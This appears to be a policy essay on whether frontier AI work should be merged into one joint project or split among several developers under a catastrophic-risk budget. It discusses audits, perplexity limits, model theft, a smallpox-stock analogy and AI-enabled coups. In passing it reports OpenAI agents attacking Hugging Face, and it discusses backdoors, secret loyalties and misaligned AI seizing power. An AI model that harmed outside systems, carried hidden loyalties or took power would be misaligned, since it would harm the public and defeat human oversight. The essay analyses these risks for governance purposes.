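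The difference between 1.97 and 2 mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that a model meets it when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In a securities filing a few days earlier, the company had said only that it might meet it soon. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the early warning threshold.

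METR's estimate from test scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the staff analysed the data, so it could not show whether Anthropic was above or below the threshold. A developer with a 0.25% share of a risk budget would have a similar reason to report 0.24%. A regulator could reduce this temptation by counting the upper end of the plausible range against each developer's share. Developers would then benefit from producing evidence that narrowed the range, rather than from arguing over the central figure.

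A regulator would also need to run its own tests. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as negative. It also judged the company's evidence too weak to show that the risk from automated research was very low. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because its own tests had shown that the model couldn't do such research in important fields. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the company's evidence.

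Anthropic also controlled what the public could learn from these audits. It could veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it removed nothing. METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything from its study of research speed, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other AI developers.

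A joint project could not cite competition as a reason for secrecy, as it would have no competitors at the frontier. It might be just as secretive, though, because its member governments would want to keep its methods from thieves and excluded states. In either structure, the regulator would need a legal right to see everything. Public releases are a poor substitute for that access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when unreleased models are included.

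### OpenAI's yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a simpler measure. AI companies would agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. They would not cross a limit until they reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

To calculate perplexity, a tester gives a model some text it hasn't seen and records the probability the model assigned to each word fragment that came next. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*) over all the fragments, and perplexity is e^loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and that OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. These correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1. A perplexity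 of 2.7 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely fragments.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea a week later. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. The proposal is so far less definite than COSPAR's limit, which specified a number.

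Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data but doubted that loss was the right measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of ability, so a limit on loss would have treated them the same. Kaplan also warned that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

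Companies could also manipulate the measure. Developers usually want their models to do well on tests, but under a limit they would want a worse score, which is much easier to get. For example, OpenAI tests its models on its own private code. A company that does this could worsen its score by choosing code that is harder to predict, or by leaving some code out of pretraining and teaching it to the model later.

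Kaplan notes that the scores also aren't comparable between companies, because each uses its own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that models split text into fragments differently, which also changes the scores. Mowshowitz still considers the measure useful, mainly for comparing models from the same developer. But OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, so the measure would have missed most of the company's progress in that time.

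A regulator could fix some of these problems by testing every model on the same secret text and measuring the loss per character instead of per fragment. It could also test finished models on difficult tasks, which would capture the effects of reinforcement learning. A joint project would make comparison over time easier, since it would probably use the same tests throughout.

Even with a perfect measure of a model's ability, a regulator would not know how much of the risk budget the model uses. Perplexity, like the number of spores on a spacecraft, is measurable and worth limiting, but the regulator still has to estimate how likely a model with that ability is to cause a catastrophe.

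### One set of accounts or several

The work saved by auditing one project instead of four is a weak argument for merging them. METR's study of Anthropic took about 28 weeks of one person's time, so four such studies would take about 110 weeks, or a little over two years. A full risk audit would need far more, since METR examined only one question, but companies that spend billions on computing power could afford even fifty times as much. A merged project would also be larger than any of the four and take longer to audit. One auditor can already cover several companies, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month.

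The time audits take is a bigger problem than their cost. METR published its view of Anthropic's July models in November. An audit that finishes after a model has been in use for months can't prevent the developer from exceeding its risk budget. NASA set its limits before launch, and an AI regulator would have to approve risk estimates before training or release. If qualified auditors were scarce, a joint project could get approval sooner because it would not have to wait while they examined its rivals.

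When there are several developers, a regulator can compare each one's data with the others'. When METR used test scores from all developers' models, its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. A regulator with only Anthropic's data would have had no reason to look for an explanation. In a related idea that economists call yardstick competition, a regulator who can't see a local monopoly's true costs judges them by those of similar firms elsewhere. Similarly, if three AI developers reported a 0.2% risk for similar models and a fourth reported 0.05%, the regulator would know to check the fourth estimate first.

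Comparison would not reveal an error that every developer made. The flight projects of the 1970s could all have agreed on the same wrong value for *P*g. AI developers might likewise share a false belief about how often training produces dangerous aims.

Independent errors, on the other hand, partly cancel out. Suppose a regulator estimates a joint project's risk at 1%, but the true figure is equally likely to be 0.4% or 1.6%. The project then has a 50% chance of being over a 1% limit. Now suppose four developers each have an estimated risk of 0.25%, with a true figure equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.4%, and the errors are independent. Their combined risk has a 31% chance of being over 1% and a 6% chance of reaching 1.6%, compared with 50% for each in the joint project. The average risk is 1% in both cases, so the difference matters only to governments that especially want to avoid large overruns.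 If the errors are the same for all four developers, splitting the budget loses this advantage.

A joint project and separate developers both have reasons to underreport how much of the risk budget they use, but a joint project may also face a conflict of interest if the governments that own it appoint its auditors. Rival companies could report one another's violations, though they might also make false accusations that would take time to investigate.

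An auditor has to look for omitted risks as well as low estimates. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found it odd that Anthropic's August report left cyber risks out of its main threat models. If four developers left out different risks, auditors could find the gaps by comparing their reports, but a joint project's auditors would have to find them without other developers' reports to compare.

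Penalties are probably easier to enforce against several developers than against one joint project. If one of four equal companies exceeds its share, suspending it would temporarily stop about a quarter of frontier work. Suspending a joint project would stop all of it, including safety research, so its managers might reasonably doubt that governments would do it. Governments could instead dismiss the managers and let the work continue, but that threat would be convincing only if the governments had not themselves approved exceeding the risk budget.

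## Single points of failure

A single point of failure is a part whose failure brings down everything that depends on it. A joint project would be one if governments couldn't suspend it without stopping all frontier work. Engineers usually add backups for such parts. Backups keep a service available unless every supplier fails, but they don't help when a single failure anywhere is irreversible.

Suppose each of four independent developers has a 5% chance of going out of service. The chance that all four do is about 0.0006%, 8,000 times lower than for a single developer. Suppose each also has a 5% chance of doing something irreversible. The chance that at least one does is 18.5%, almost four times as high as for a single developer. Whether several developers are safer than a joint project therefore depends on how the joint project might fail. It might stop working, have its model stolen, or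 rely on a safety method with a flaw that nobody outside can find.

### A halt with no substitute

A joint project could stop if its member governments quarrelled over money or control, a war destroyed its main data centre, or an accident forced a long suspension. Hospitals and companies that used its models would then have no other supplier, and its safety research would stop too.

Having several developers would prevent most of this harm, because customers could switch to another supplier. But the chance of losing every supplier is higher than 0.0006% if the developers depend on the same things. If there is a 1% chance that a chip shortage stops all of them, the chance of losing every supplier is at least 1%, however many there are.

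A halt to the joint project would mostly reduce the benefit from the risk budget without adding to the risk. But it could be dangerous if the models stayed in use after the people who monitored them had left. A breakup could be worse than a halt. If five member governments each left with a copy of the model and some of the staff, five developers with no risk budget would replace one that had kept within its limit.

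A joint project could create its own backups, for instance by running its models in several countries under contracts that would survive a political dispute. But each extra copy of the weights would be another target for thieves. The project could reduce this risk by encrypting a spare copy and splitting the key among five governments, so that any three could restore the service together but none could do so alone.

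### Stealing the frontier model

Having more developers mostly adds places to steal a model from. A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so the owner doesn't need a replacement from another developer, and other developers can't get the stolen copy back.

Someone who has a model's weights can practise attacking it in private until an attack works. If banks and power companies all relied on that model to defend their computers, they would all be exposed. Having several developers could reduce this harm by giving them other frontier models to switch to.

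Forethought distinguishes security exposure that grows with the number of projects from exposure that grows with staff and buildings. A merger can reduce only the first kind. If three companies with 100 employees each merged, a spy would still have 300 people to bribe, but the security team would have only one set of software to check.

Forethought expects a single project to be better guarded because it would have more money than any one company and closer access to government security services. But attackers would also try harder, so Forethought is unsure whether theft would become less likely. It thinks a single project is more likely to keep model weights from weaker groups than from China, which has the skill to steal them and might have more reason to if the merger intensified the race.

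How much a single project could improve security depends on how good security is now. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, grade AI security on a five-level scale. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk, describes level 1 as protection against amateurs and level 3 as protection against criminal syndicates and insiders, and guesses that most frontier companies are between levels 2 and 3. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for level 5, which could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states.

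Reaching level 5 may not require a merger. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to get American AI systems there, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) contains a design for level 5 buildings where trained models could run. Several companies could use the same design. Forethought thinks the US government could and would provide or require strong security for several projects, though its authors say they aren't security experts. But if vetted staff and specialist equipment were scarce, one project could probably reach level 5 sooner than four.

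Merging would do less to protect the ideas behind the models. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that a company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, whereas its techniques are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. They list 44 ways such knowledge could leak. Their main defence is compartmentalisation, which limits how many people know a whole secret. Separate rival companies already provide some of this protection, since a spy at one learns mainly that company's methods. A joint project would have to create similar divisions among its own staff.

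Attackers can also target several developers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to US agencies, six firms based in China ran large campaigns to extract capabilities from four developers' models: Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Distillation uses a model's answers and doesn't require its weights, so a joint project that sold access would be exposed too. It might notice suspicious customers sooner than four separate companies, which would have to compare records to see all of a customer's accounts.

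### When one target is safer than four

To estimate how many more theft attempts a better-guarded project could withstand, suppose for illustration that four companies each face five serious attempts in ten years, and that each attempt has a 2% chance of success. The chance that at least one of the 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%.

Suppose a joint project is guarded well enough to cut each attack's chance of success to 0.5%. Because it is a more valuable target, it may attract more attacks, or more skilled attackers who succeed 1% of the time.

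| Attempts on the joint project in ten years | Chance of theft at 0.5% per attempt | Chance of theft at 1% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 18% |
| 40 | 18% | 33% |
| 80 | 33% | 55% |
| 160 | 55% | 80% |

At 0.5% per attempt, the joint project matches the four companies' 33% when it faces about 81 attempts, roughly 16 times as many as each company did. At 1%, the break-even point is about 40 attempts. In general, if each of *N* companies faces *a* attempts that succeed with probability *q*, and the joint project faces *b* attempts that succeed with probability *r*, the risks are about equal when:

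*b* × *r* = *N* × *a* × *q*

The joint project is safer if the success rate falls by a larger factor than the total number of attempts rises. For example, if there are four times as many attempts, the success rate must fall to a quarter of what it was to keep the risk the same.

Other assumptions lower the break-even point. If half of each company's risk came from flaws common to all four, such as a fault in software they all use, the chance that thieves would steal at least one model would fall to about 22%. The joint project would then break even at 49 attempts, each with a 0.5% chance of success. A joint project might also have a stronger model than any company would have built alone. If a thief with that model was twice as likely to cause a catastrophe, the break-even point in the original example would fall from 81 attempts to about 36.

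Theft matters to a global budget because the thief becomes another developer, one with no share of the budget and no regulator. If a thief had a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, a 33% chance of theft from the four companies would use up the whole 1% budget before they had trained anything. A joint project that faced 20 theft attempts, each with a 0.5% chance of success, would use about 0.3%. Because this risk leaves less of the budget for useful work, a regulator might reasonably insist on strong security before it allowed anyone to train a frontier model.

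### A flaw that nobody outside can find

A joint project might adopt a safety method that passes every test the project runs but fails when its models become more capable. Its staff would have trained in the same place, so they might share the mistaken assumption behind the method.

Rivals could help because they have the skill and the motive to find such a flaw. They train similar models, so they know how methods fail in practice, and they may win customers by showing that a competitor's product is unsafe. If a rival uses a different method and its models behave differently in the same situation, researchers also have a reason to look for the cause.

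But rivals usually can't see inside each other's companies or test each other's unreleased models. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the victim raised the alarm. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, and OpenAI revealed days later that its models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). Outsiders noticed because the damage had reached them, which would be too late if the damage were irreversible. Rivals may also keep quiet about a flaw in a method they use themselves, since exposing it would hurt their business.

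Rivals also add risk. Suppose hidden flaws would give any project a 1% risk of catastrophe if no outsider checked it. If there are four companies, and each independently finds 30% of the flaws in every rival's project, about a third of each project's flaws survive and its risk falls to 0.34%. The total for the four projects is then about 1.4%, which is higher than the 1% risk from one joint project that no outsider checks. Each company would have to find more than 37% of a rival's flaws to bring the total below 1%. If each found half, the total would fall to 0.5%.

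That calculation assumes that the projects fail independently and that rivals notice different problems. If separately built models share many flaws, extra projects add less risk, but rivals are also more likely to miss the same problems.

Outside evaluators could criticize a joint project without training frontier models themselves. If they found two-thirds of the project's hidden flaws, its risk would fall to about a third of a percent, and there would be no rival projects to add to it. To be as useful as rivals, evaluators would need the project's weights, its training records and enough computing power to run their own experiments. Governments could motivate them by paying for each serious flaw they found and protecting their right to publish. Some evaluators could develop a different safety method on smaller models, which would provide the comparison that a rival would.

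Keeping these evaluators skilled would be harder. If only one organisation trained frontier models, people could learn to train them only by working there. Evaluators would have to hire its former staff, who might share its assumptions, or send their own people to work there temporarily. They would not face this choice if several companies employed people with the same skills. Rivals would therefore become more valuable as critics the longer a joint project lasted, though the project's owners could slow the decline in evaluators' skills by regularly moving staff between training and evaluating models.

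### From 75 smallpox laboratories to two

With smallpox, governments have already had to decide how many places should hold something that could kill millions of people. After the last natural case, in Somalia in 1977, the main remaining danger was the virus in laboratory freezers.

*Smallpox and Its Eradication*, the history of the campaign run by the World Health Organization (WHO), describes how officials tried to find the remaining laboratory stocks of smallpox virus. In 1975 the WHO wrote to governments and to 823 laboratories, and 74 replied that they held the virus. A laboratory in Beijing also had it, bringing the total to 75. The WHO asked all but a few to destroy their samples or hand them over, reasoning that fewer laboratories meant less chance of an escape. By July 1977 only 18 still had the virus.

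One of these was at the University of Birmingham's medical school, in England. In the summer of 1978 its virus infected Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked on the floor above. Parker died, and her mother caught a mild case and recovered. Nobody has established how the virus reached Parker. Mortimer (2018) judges that the laboratory's premises were inadequate and that it should already have stopped the work.

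The attempt to reduce the number of laboratories may have made the Birmingham work more hazardous. The WHO had rejected the laboratory's application to become an official smallpox centre. An official inquiry found that smallpox work there had risen substantially as the laboratory's head, Henry Bedson, tried to finish before it closed, although he had told the WHO that the work was falling. AI developers that expected to lose their right to train frontier models would have a similar reason to hurry. Governments planning a merger would therefore need to control the risk during the transition as well as afterwards.

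The outbreak changed other directors' minds. Five of the eight remaining European laboratories gave up their stocks by the end of 1979. Worldwide, the number of laboratories holding stocks fell from 13 at the end of 1978 to seven a year later and two at the end of 1983.

Having several laboratories had also been useful, because they could check one another's results. A laboratory in Moscow reported finding viruses identical to smallpox in wild animals from Zaire, and suggested that they had developed from monkeypox. If so, smallpox could have returned from nature at any time. Scientists in London and Atlanta tested this by growing mutants from monkeypox, and found them clearly different from smallpox. The Moscow results most likely came from smallpox samples contaminating other cultures. The Birmingham laboratory was studying the same group of viruses when Parker fell ill, so the accident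 came from work meant to settle an important safety question.

The two laboratories that kept the smallpox virus were in Atlanta and Moscow. Tucker explains in *The Smallpox Destruction Debate* that they had been the WHO's reference laboratories during the eradication campaign and had the largest collections. In 1979 the commission that certified eradication recommended that at most four laboratories keep the virus. According to *40 Years without Smallpox*, four had it in 1981, including one in South Africa and one in Britain. The WHO history says South Africa's last objections disappeared once scientists had copied the virus's whole genome as harmless fragments of DNA.

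Politics probably explains why two sites kept smallpox virus stocks instead of one. Sandakhchiev, in *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks*, recalls that the Cold War made each superpower suspect that the other might turn smallpox research into a weapon. It is hard to imagine either letting the other hold the only stock. But the second site was not a very good backup for research. When both centres built new laboratories in the early 1980s, all work with the live virus stopped for more than three years.

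The WHO's advisers repeatedly recommended destroying all the remaining stocks of smallpox virus. The Institute of Medicine's *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999) records that in January 1999 five of the nine members of the WHO's smallpox committee voted to destroy the stocks immediately, two to destroy them after a review in five years, and two to keep them indefinitely. Later that year, under pressure from the United States, the WHO's member states approved more research instead. According to Tucker, the main argument for keeping the virus was that other countries might have hidden stocks, so scientists needed the live virus to develop drugs and better vaccines. Those who wanted to destroy it replied that an accident was still possible and that any authorised scientist could smuggle out a sample.

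Hidden stocks were a reasonable worry, because the WHO had no power to verify that laboratories had destroyed their samples. Forgotten virus turned up in California and Tanzania in 1979. More seriously, a Soviet official who defected in 1992 said the Soviet Union had secretly produced tonnes of smallpox as a weapon. Reducing the number of laboratories had made accidents less likely but left the virus with a government that was allegedly preparing to use it. A joint AI project could have the same weakness, because the people in charge might use it to seize power.

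An escape of smallpox is also easier to recover from than the worst AI failures. Smallpox spread fairly slowly, through face-to-face contact, and a vaccine existed. In Birmingham, health officials quarantined 260 people and vaccinated more than 500, and the outbreak ended after two cases. Governments could accept a second repository because they could probably contain an accident. Nobody has an equivalent of the vaccine for an AI that has escaped human control, so a second frontier project would need a stronger justification than a second smallpox repository did.

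The DNA fragments are a better template for an AI backup, because they preserved much of what scientists needed without being infectious. A joint project could similarly give outside institutions its safety research, test results and older, weaker models, so that others could rebuild its work if the project collapsed. But an archive that was harmless at first could become more dangerous as better methods and cheaper computing power made it easier to turn old findings into a frontier model. Tucker gave a similar warning about smallpox, saying that laboratories would soon be able to make the virus from its published genetic sequence.

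## Concentrated power as a risk the budget may or may not count

A joint project could avoid every accident and prevent the theft of its models, yet still end in disaster if the people running it used its AI to take over a country or the world. Whether the risk of such a takeover counts against the budget depends on how governments define catastrophe. In the running example, catastrophe means more than a million deaths or an irreversible loss of human control, and a dictator with obedient AI might cause neither.

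### How a merger concentrates power

In their note for Forethought on Western AI projects, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue that a merged project would have far more power than any of the companies it replaced, most directly because it would have no Western rival with similar capability. It would take over its competitors' resources and would no longer need to sell its best model to keep up with them. A company whose rival is a month behind would soon lose customers if it kept a much better model to itself, but a monopoly could do so for years. If the monopoly's leaders turned that model against the public, nobody else in the West would have one strong enough to resist.

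Outsiders would also have less access to advanced AI. Hadshar and Davidson expect this to matter much more than access to chatbots does today, because future systems could give people far more control over their own lives. People without those systems would be weak compared with the project. For instance, a newspaper investigating the project might have to use whatever AI the project chose to sell it.

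A single project would probably also grow closer to the US government. Officials will work closely with AI developers however many there are, but their attention, including the president's, is limited, so a single project would get more of it than each of several companies would. The project would also gain more of the state's resources, and it and the government would become less independent of each other.

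Finally, a merger would make secret loyalties harder to detect. These are hidden biases in an AI system towards its developers or some other small group. A system might give millions of people advice that subtly favours that group, or contain a backdoor that lets the group take control of it. Most people with the skill to find such things work for the frontier developers, and a merger would give them the same employer. But competition can also help a plotter. Forethought grants in a footnote that fierce competition gives chief executives an excuse to move fast and skip proper checks.

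This concentration of power is the main reason Forethought judges centralising "probably net bad". It lists seven ways it could be wrong:

- Governments might be able to secure one project but not several.
- They might fail to regulate racing between Western companies.
- China might not speed up much in response to a merger.
- Somebody might design safeguards strong enough for a single project, although Forethought hadn't seen any.
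- AI takeover, or the spread of world-ending technology, might be a big enough danger to outweigh the rest.
- A good version of a single project might be achievable, or the achievable versions of several projects might be bad.
- Centralisation might be inevitable.

A binding budget would weaken the first two reasons for merging, because it would cap the risk from theft and racing whether or not developers merged. It would cap the danger from concentrated power only if it counted that danger.

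### Taking power with fewer helpers

People who seize power have usually needed soldiers to obey them and officials to keep the state running, and enough refusals can stop a coup. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a related argument that strikes, consumer choice and voting may restrain the powerful less once AI can replace people's work.

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar examined this danger in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Cognitive Revolution's notes to an interview with Davidson, lists three forms it could take: secret loyalties, singular loyalties and exclusive access. AI systems with singular loyalties openly obey one leader, even when given illegal orders that the staff they replaced would have refused. With exclusive access, a few people have AI that nobody else can match for planning, hacking or designing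 weapons.

A joint project would probably have exclusive access to the most capable AI unless it shared its best models. The risk of AI systems being loyal to a single leader depends less on the number of developers than on the rules governments set for AI in their armies and ministries. A president could demand obedient systems from four companies as easily as from one project, although one of the four might refuse.

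Armies are the most worrying case. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that someone, possibly already in office, could take control of an automated army through a backdoor, an insider's hidden instructions, a cyberattack or political subversion. *How to make the future better* suggests using a wider range of military AI suppliers. If a joint project supplied all of an army's systems, a single backdoor might be enough to take control of the whole army, whereas if four developers each supplied a quarter of the systems, a backdoor in one developer's AI would give control of only that quarter.

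But having several developers also gives more people the chance to try to seize power. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that if several people have access to an obedient AGI, any of them could try to subjugate everyone else. Suppose each project's leaders have a 5% chance of attempting to seize power over ten years, and an attempt by a joint project's leaders has a 12% chance of success. The joint project's seizure risk is then 0.6%. Four developers would make about four times as many attempts, so their combined risk is lower only if each attempt has less than a 3% chance of success. To reduce their combined risk to 0.1%, rivals and governments would have to defeat 199 of every 200 attempts, or deter most of the leaders from trying.

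Rivals can do this only if their AI is nearly as strong as the plotter's. A commenter on Forethought's note observed that each of them would then also have a model worth stealing.

### What the law and the experts count

A legal definition of catastrophic risk can easily leave out seizures of power. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, contains the state's definition, which covers a single incident in which a frontier model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

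A coup in which AI systems followed their owner's orders would probably fall outside this definition. The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so a president who used emergency powers to take over a joint project might not legally create a catastrophic risk.

The Delphi survey, by contrast, counted "authoritarian lock-in" as catastrophic. Its experts put the chance of a catastrophe from power centralisation between 2025 and 2030 at 18%, or 11% if governments and companies made pragmatic efforts to prevent harm from AI. But this category includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits as well as seizures of power. Davidson's narrower estimate is about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years. If the risk were constant, that would be about 3.5% over ten years, more than three times the running budget. None of these figures measures how much a merger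 would add to the risk.

Governments that wanted the budget to count seizures of power would have to define them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power is not a catastrophe in itself, and that anyone who predicts a catastrophe from it has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why nobody can correct it. A budget could therefore count only seizures that people can no longer reverse. It would include a government that used AI to end elections permanently, but not a monopoly that overcharged its customers.

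### A break-even example

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose either four developers or one joint project could do the same frontier work over ten years. With four developers, the risk of catastrophe from accidents and misuse is 0.9%, and the risk that somebody uses their AI to seize power is 0.1%. The joint project duplicates less work and has no rival to race, so its risk from accidents and misuse is 0.4%.

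If the budget leaves out seizures of power, the joint project is clearly better, because it uses 0.4% of risk, with its political danger uncounted, while the four developers use 0.9%. If the budget includes seizures, the developers use the full 1%. The joint project would match that total if its seizure risk were 0.6%, six times the developers' 0.1%.

| Joint project's seizure risk | Total if seizures don't count | Total if seizures count | What remains of the 1% if seizures count |
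|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.6% | 0.4% | 1.0% | Nothing |
| 1.0% | 0.4% | 1.4% | Over by 0.4% |

A narrow definition can also increase the danger, because the joint project could use its remaining 0.6% for more work regardless of its seizure risk. If that risk were 1%, the true total would reach 2% while the official accounts showed 1%. The four developers would have only 0.1% left, and using it would bring their true total to 1.1%.

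A limit on probability treats every catastrophe as equally bad, and governments may disagree with that. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) quotes the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, who thought AI could create "infinitely stable dictatorships". If a seizure of power is *w* times as bad as the other catastrophes, the joint project breaks even at a seizure risk of:

0.1% + 0.5%/*w*

That is 0.35% if a seizure of power is twice as bad and 1.1% if it is half as bad. According to the Delphi survey, authoritarian lock-in might belong in the same class as more than 100 million deaths rather than one million. If so, *w* could be around 100, and the joint project would have to be almost as unlikely to produce a dictator as the four developers are.

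An attempt to seize power can also cause an accident. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that people attempting a coup would have to trust their AI and couldn't easily have other people oversee it, so a misaligned system might take power for itself. This counts against whichever structure produces more attempts, even if most of them fail. Suppose leaders make attempts at the 5% rate used earlier, and misaligned AI takes over in 1% of those attempts. That adds 0.05 percentage points to the joint project's risk and about 0.2 to the four developers' risk, which raises the break-even point from 0.6% to 0.75%.

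Estimating the risk that the joint project would seize power would be awkward, because the governments that owned it would be judging how likely they were to abuse it. Enforcement would be harder still, because a regulator can punish a developer that has too many accidents, but a project that had seized power could abolish the regulator. Forethought asks what would stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had that much power. A regulator would therefore need to count this risk against the budget early, while it could still make the project comply.

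### A few companies could hold too much power

Dividing the budget wouldn't spread power very widely, since only a handful of companies develop frontier models. Three companies could collude, and their heads answer to far fewer people than an elected government does. Forethought accepts that merging projects into one matters less if power would be concentrated anyway.

But even one rival may provide much of the protection. If each rival has an independent 80% chance of exposing a plot, the first removes 80% of the danger. Four more together remove less than 20%, and each adds its own risk of accidents. A co-author of Forethought's note, who had become more worried about racing since writing it, later commented that two projects were probably better than one, and probably also better than six.

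The number of companies might also shrink without any merger, as training becomes more expensive. Forethought replies that a second company can survive as long as the market's revenue is more than double the cost of training. If training cost $100 billion and the market was worth $250 billion, two companies could split the market and both make money. Competition law would also discourage a monopoly.

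A more serious danger is that one company could use AI to improve its own AI and get so far ahead that nobody could catch up. Forethought is very concerned about this, but thinks governments could make it unlikely. They could supervise how the leading company trains and uses its models, and require it to sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best. They could also make it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model.

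Splitting a risk budget among many developers would not by itself prevent power from becoming concentrated. Equal shares limit how much danger each developer may create, but a developer with better safety methods could build much stronger models with the same share. Trading would make the problem worse, because the leader could buy its rivals' shares and become a single project that no government had agreed to. A regulator that allowed trading would need to limit how much of the budget one developer could hold.

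The break-even point depends heavily on how likely such a lead is. Suppose there is a 20% chance that one of the four developers pulls decisively ahead, and that the seizure risk is then 2%, because a private company has fewer checks. If the risk otherwise stays at 0.1%, the average seizure risk is 0.48%. This brings the four developers' total risk to 1.38%, which is over the budget, and the joint project breaks even at a seizure risk of 0.98%.

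### Whether several governments would stop a dictator

Several governments own the joint project in this comparison, whereas "Western" mostly means American in Forethought's 2024 note. Shared ownership weakens the argument about close ties to one government.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if the first AGI project became so powerful that it was in effect a world government. If a private company ran the project, the chief executive might outwit or ignore the board and become a dictator. If several governments ran it, the others could oppose one that became authoritarian. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adds that each member would demand checks and balances because it feared the others. It also argues that few leaders of democracies want to rule as autocrats, so the median leader is much less likely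 to want to than a leader picked at random.

For example, if each of five leaders independently has a 10% chance of wanting to rule as an autocrat, the chance that at least three of them do is only 0.9%. That figure assumes a majority controls the project. If one country holds most of the data centres, its leader might be able to seize them however the others vote, unless the project's design prevents it. The leaders' ambitions also may not be independent, since a war or a financial crisis could make several governments more authoritarian at once.

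A project run by several governments would also face fewer outside checks. Forethought expects that a private company would be the least likely to become a world government, because its own government starts out much stronger and could take control of it. Other countries could restrain a project run by one government by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips. A coalition would be harder to restrain if it included the countries that make those parts. Multinational control therefore makes a takeover from within less likely, but harder to resist if it happens.

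Forethought tentatively favours an international project over the other options it considers feasible, but concentration of power is one of its main hesitations when comparing such a project with well-regulated private companies. Both 2026 notes are unfinished, and neither estimates the chance of a seizure of power under any of these arrangements. One could reasonably think a multinational project is safer than a national one and still be unsure whether it is safer than four regulated companies.

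### Lost access and pluralism

A joint project could leave people worse off even if nobody seized power. Some critics object to any organisation strong enough to take over the world, because everyone else would live at its mercy even if it behaved well. They also worry that such a project would attract people who want power. And they worry that people with that much power no longer need anyone's approval, which removes one of the main pressures to behave decently.

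Those last two worries make a seizure more likely, so they belong in the risk budget if seizures count. Living at the project's mercy, however, is certain from the day the project becomes that powerful. If it counted as a catastrophe, its probability would be 100%, a hundred times the whole budget, and no joint project could go ahead. It makes more sense to treat it as a loss of benefit, which governments can weigh against the extra medicines or safety research a joint project might produce.

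Worse access to AI can count as both a lost benefit and an added risk without double counting. If a joint project sells its models late or at high prices, people lose useful services even if nothing goes wrong. The same policy also adds risk if it makes a coup more likely by leaving outsiders too weak to resist one.

In the comments on Forethought's note, one reader dismissed the first kind of loss, saying people could wait a few more years for AI. A co-author replied that the real worry was a gap in power between those with AI and those without, which could have long-term effects. The reader has a good point about delay alone. If a joint project delivered the same medical AI two years late, some patients would suffer, but later patients would lose nothing.

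Pluralism is harder to judge. Forethought hopes for a future in which many groups can explore different ways of living, and thinks concentrated power makes that less likely. *AGI and World Government* offers a crude measure of part of this, the number of people a governing body represents. Going from one ruler to a coalition that represents a hundred million people multiplies that number by a hundred million, while going from that coalition to all eight billion people multiplies it by only 80. By this measure, most of the loss comes from dictatorship, which a broad risk budget would already limit.

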